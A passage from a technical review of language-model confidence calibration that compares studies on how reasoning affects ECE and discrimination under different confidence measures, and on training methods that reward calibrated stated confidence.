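Both groups were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the two harder ones, as the hard-easy effect predicts. Part of this could come from the answer format. On SciQ and SAT-EN, models had to divide 100% between four options, which may have discouraged very high confidence, whereas on BoolQ they gave a single number. But models also had to give a figure for every option on LSAT-AR, and they were very overconfident there.

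The large gap on LSAT-AR comes mainly from differences in accuracy, since mean confidence was similar in the two groups. The gap also doesn't match how the models are labeled. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models got 95% to 97% right, with ECEs from 0.01 to 0.15. The other seven models, including both Claude Sonnets, got 29% to 45% right, with ECEs from 0.32 to 0.57.

The prompt limited the written reasoning to 100 words, which is very little for a logic game. A model with a separate reasoning stream could solve the puzzle there first, but the scores suggest the Claude Sonnets ran without their optional thinking mode. If so, their low slopes on LifeEval did not depend on long reasoning. The LSAT-AR results also cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers dropped a question whenever at least one model gave no usable answer.

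A model's confidence can track difficulty well on LifeEval and poorly elsewhere. OpenAI's o3 had a mean confidence of 83% on both BoolQ and SciQ, although its accuracy was 86% on one and 98% on the other. On SAT-EN it was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident, which gave it the second-worst ECE of any model on that set. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers it was shown an average 96% chance of being correct, but only 52% were. Its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of all 11 models.

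Averages over a mixture of question sets are weak evidence of whether a model is generally overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall, but giving each of the six sets equal weight produces 80% and 73%. A different mixture of hard and easy questions could turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

They present the hard-easy effect in language models as a new finding, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already reported it for Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That paper used physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. It found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did, although the human figures came from an earlier experiment with different questions. Education level was also a poor measure of difficulty,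 since GPT-4o got 96% of the college biology questions right but only 72% of the high school physics questions.

Xu and colleagues also asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, without answering any. For Llama 3, this cut ECE on expert chemistry from 0.47 to 0.22, compared with asking for the estimate along with the answers. On college biology, where the model was right about 90% of the time, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Llama 3's confidence still varied little with difficulty. The method mostly lowered its confidence on both hard and easy questions, which improved calibration only where the model had been overconfident.

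## Calibration of the same model with and without reasoning

On LifeEval, reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models, but the two groups also differed in training. *The Cost of Reasoning*, a March 2026 study of models that take images as well as text, provides the most complete comparison within the same model. It tested four open models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) with and without an instruction to think step by step.

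They used four datasets. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog, OK-VQA asks questions about a picture that need general knowledge, MathVista has mathematics problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level exam questions. For each of the 16 pairs of model and dataset, they calculated ECE for three confidence measures that always lie between 0 and 1:

- **Token probability:** the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.
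- **Self-report:** the model sees its own answer and has to reply "yes" or "no" when asked if it is confident. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the reasoning condition, the model also reasons before this reply.
- **Agreement:** the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

With reasoning, ECE got worse in 13 of the 16 pairs when confidence was measured by token probability and in 6 when it was measured by self-report. It improved in all 16 when confidence was measured by agreement. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200 by token probability and fell from 0.179 to 0.125 by agreement. Accuracy hardly changed (63.7% without reasoning and 62.6% with it), so nearly all of the rise in ECE came from higher confidence.

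### Dataset difficulty or the choice of measure

These are averages over the four models, without and then with reasoning, from the easiest dataset to the hardest:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, self-report | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 72% → 75% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| MathVista | 58% → 64% | 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
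| OK-VQA | 52% → 46% | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 32% → 38% | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.38 |

Difficulty can't explain whether reasoning improves or worsens calibration, because the result depends on how confidence is measured, even on the same questions. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, reasoning raised ECE by 0.10 when confidence was measured by token probability, but lowered it by 0.17 when confidence was measured by agreement.

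Difficulty might still affect the size of the change. The average harm to token probability grows from the easiest dataset to the hardest, but individual models don't follow this order. For Qwen3-VL-8B, ECE rose most on the pet photographs, its easiest dataset. For the 32B version, ECE rose most on OK-VQA and fell slightly on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

In 13 of the 16 pairs, the ECE of self-reported confidence improved where reasoning raised accuracy and worsened where reasoning lowered it. The changes in ECE and accuracy had a correlation of −0.73. On OK-VQA, all four models were less accurate with reasoning, and their self-reports were less well calibrated. As before, some of this relationship arises because accuracy is used to compute ECE.

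*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) calls task complexity the primary driver of expected calibration error (ECE) for token probability in multimodal models. On a scale of 0 to 100, ECE was typically below 5 on ScienceQA, but GPT-4o's reached 54.85 on the diagram questions in AI2D. This finding doesn't show how reasoning changes calibration. It is also unclear whether AI2D is hard, since Caldarella and colleagues found that the image model MM-Eureka answered 82% of it correctly without reasoning.

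### Why one piece of reasoning makes the answer look certain

A model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes its final answer. The final answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, whether it is right or wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* calls this implicit answer conditioning. In one example, a model misreads a length of 2 inches as 3, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on it.

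A formula shows why agreement escapes the problem. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a possible piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the overall chance that the model gives that answer is:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Token probability after reasoning measures only the last factor, for the single piece of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose six of ten attempts reason their way to A and four to B. Each attempt ends with a token probability near 1 for its own answer, but the agreement on A is 0.6. Sampling several attempts captures the uncertainty about which answer the reasoning will reach.

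To test their explanation, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer while reasoning, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Masking the answer raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

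On MathVista, masking the answer recovered much less of the loss. The ratio rose from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. This is weaker evidence for the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a mathematical argument can determine its result without stating it. The paper also rules out length as the cause of the higher confidence, because confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer.

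The same thing happens in text-only models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked confidence in the final answer during reasoning and found that it was mostly near 0 or near 1. A single sentence usually moved it from one to the other. For gemma-4-26B, that sentence often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), where models rated videos on a numerical scale, turning thinking on pushed the probability of the chosen rating close to 1 in all three reasoning models tested.

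### Agreement and the 18-task study

Reasoning improves the calibration of agreement between sampled answers partly because agreement is so poorly calibrated without it. Without reasoning, a model tends to repeat the same short answer even when it is wrong. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, Gemma3-4B's majority answers were right 18.6% of the time, and the ECE of 0.752 implies that about 94% of its sampled answers agreed, if it was overconfident in every bin. With reasoning, accuracy was 20.3% and agreement dropped to about 75%. The model was barely more accurate, but its lower agreement better reflected how often it was wrong.

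In their study of 18 tasks, Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement, the measure that reasoning is most likely to improve. Their label-only models also gave consistent wrong answers. The calibration gains they found may therefore not hold for token probability, and a study of the same models using that measure could have found the opposite.

The choice of measure also matters when deciding whether to use reasoning. Without reasoning, token probability had the lowest ECE of the three measures in 13 of the 16 pairs, and with reasoning, agreement did. Agreement with reasoning was better calibrated than token probability without reasoning in only eight pairs: three of four on each of MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, two of four on the pet photographs and none on OK-VQA. It also requires ten answers instead of one.

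### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right both with and without reasoning:

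| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| With reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Reasoning greatly improved this model's calibration, but its confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, every answer it gave with confidence above 0.85 was correct.

Similarly, with reasoning, the ECE of Gemma3-4B's token probability on the pet photographs improved from 0.301 to 0.161, but its prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.498 to 0.200. That ratio fell for token probability in all 16 pairs, including the three where ECE improved. Its average drop was largest on the pet photographs (0.49), where the average harm to ECE was smallest. Whether reasoning does more harm on easy or hard datasets therefore depends on which of the two measures a researcher uses.

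On the pet photographs, agreement's ratio fell with reasoning for all four models, although its ECE improved. Its Spearman correlation, another measure of ranking, fell for only two. On the other three datasets, agreement ranked answers better with reasoning for every model.

Poor discrimination matters most when few false alarms are acceptable. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested text models that flag unsafe content or unsupported claims, with thinking on and off. Thinking generally raised accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe items, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without thinking and 13.8% with it. Thinking pushed the classifier's scores towards 0 and 1, so many of its wrong answers had scores as extreme as its right ones. The confidence that models stated in words improved modestly with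 thinking, but it was worse than token probability for flagging items with few false alarms. As with the image models, the effect of reasoning depended on how the researchers measured confidence.

The wording just before an answer can affect the confidence measured for it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability for the same answers, measuring token probability in three contexts, including after "Answer:" and "Guess:". It also notes that ECE treats a score as the probability that an answer is correct, though a token probability need not represent that.

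### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for reasoning. It compares six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, asking each model to choose one of ten confidence levels, such as "Likely (0.6–0.7)". The reasoning models did better on every measure counted in 33 of 36 comparisons. The count excludes ECE on the four harder datasets, which would add a fourth exception, R1-Distill-Qwen, whose ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.105 on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

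Only one of the six comparisons, Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, uses the same weights. The main results for this comparison are unreliable because the figures for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, on all six datasets, and one set is almost certainly a copying error. Qwen3 does have separate figures in a further test, in which models gave only a verbal label. In that test, thinking lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.370 to 0.246, but accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 51.6%, so a gain in accuracy can't explain the better calibration.

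Another same-model test cut off R1-Distill-Qwen-32B before it could reason. It also used GPT-4.1 to edit the model's reasoning in two ways, by removing detours such as alternative answers and backtracking, and by removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe":

| Reasoning on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without detours | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
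| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |

Reasoning adds little accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Considering alternatives seems to have made the model's stated confidence more realistic. Removing the phrases of doubt worsened calibration but improved discrimination, because the model then stated almost only two confidence levels, 95% for answers that were usually right and 65% for answers that were usually wrong.

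How the model expresses its confidence also affects the result. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead of a level, thinking barely changed Qwen3's ECE on NonambigQA (0.379 and 0.380) but raised its AUROC from 0.659 to 0.725.

### Deeper reasoning

A model that benefits from some reasoning may not benefit from more. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to make models keep reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning depth and asked for confidence from 0 to 100. Its abstract states that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but in the detailed results, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average.

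The effect varied between datasets. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from the lowest reasoning level to the highest, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, which offset about half of the accuracy gain's effect on ECE. Little changed on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. On SimpleQA, which tests short facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. GPQA and SimpleQA are both hard for these models, so difficulty doesn't explain why calibration improved on one and worsened on the other. Reasoning can help a model work out a scientific answer, but it adds little when the model doesn't know the fact being asked for.

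Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is good evidence that deeper reasoning can strengthen belief in a wrong answer. Confidence may also have risen on questions the model got right at every level, and without that figure we can't tell whether discrimination suffered.

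In the same study, a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the first copy's reasoning and gave a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident. Newer results for Claude are also mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) compares models' confidence before and after solving a problem, and finds that Claude was much less calibrated on logic problems afterward.

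Studies of numerical estimates disagree too. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), where models forecast quantities by giving a range, more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 gained little. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), more effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) measured something different, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how confident climate experts were in a statement, rather than judge its confidence in its own answers. Its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

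### A study of reasoning budgets

In June 2026, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, proposed that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then worsens. They suggest that a model commits to an early guess and then writes text that supports it. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 47 trap questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning:

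| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 74% | 98% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs can't be right. ECE adds up the gaps in all the bins without letting positive and negative gaps cancel, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

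$$\sum_m w_m\,|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)\Bigr|$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of answers in bin $m$. With no reasoning, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044. In every other row, the reported ECE is also below its minimum possible value.

Contrary to the paper's title, overconfidence was highest without reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning. Confidence stayed between 95% and 99%, so almost all of the drop came from higher accuracy.

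Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other weaknesses. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and uncertain responses may have been excluded more often. They tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. Trap questions are designed to make a wrong answer attractive, so even reliable results might not apply to ordinary questions.

### Calibration by level of difficulty

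In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured calibration at different levels of difficulty. Each problem has several solutions, and the model has to find them all. One type of problem asks for every valid course timetable and has ten levels of complexity. The other asks for every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target and has seven levels. Each level has 100 problems. The researchers compared the model's confidence in its list of solutions with its recall, the share of valid solutions that it found.

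As the problems became more complex, models with long reasoning lowered their confidence, while models with short reasoning stayed highly confident even as their recall fell sharply. This is the best evidence here that reasoning can make confidence respond to difficulty, and it resembles the pattern that Michael and colleagues found on LifeEval. But only one of the three comparisons uses the same model, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Even with thinking on, it found just 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 0.77, so confidence can respond to difficulty and still be poorly calibrated. Confidence in having found every solution may also behave differently from confidence in a single answer.

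### Training models to state better confidence

Training can reward calibration directly. A method called RLCR, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines, uses this reward:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.04 at 20%, so the model loses less if it admits doubt. With this reward, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not improve. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

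The paper attributes this to the model's behavior before training. The three models examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses a model produces, so the model had few chances to learn when low confidence was appropriate.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence. They sample 50 answers to each question, calculate the success rate $q$, and give each answer a target halfway between $q$ and its own correctness:

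$$c^*=0.5\,q+0.5\,z$$

If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong answers 0.2. The average target over all its answers is then 0.4, the same as the success rate, so the targets reflect how hard the question is for the model while separating right answers from wrong ones. Across 16 benchmarks, starting from this fine-tuned model improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with similar accuracy. *CALIBER* instead uses $q$ only for confidence stated before reasoning and $z$ only for confidence stated afterwards.
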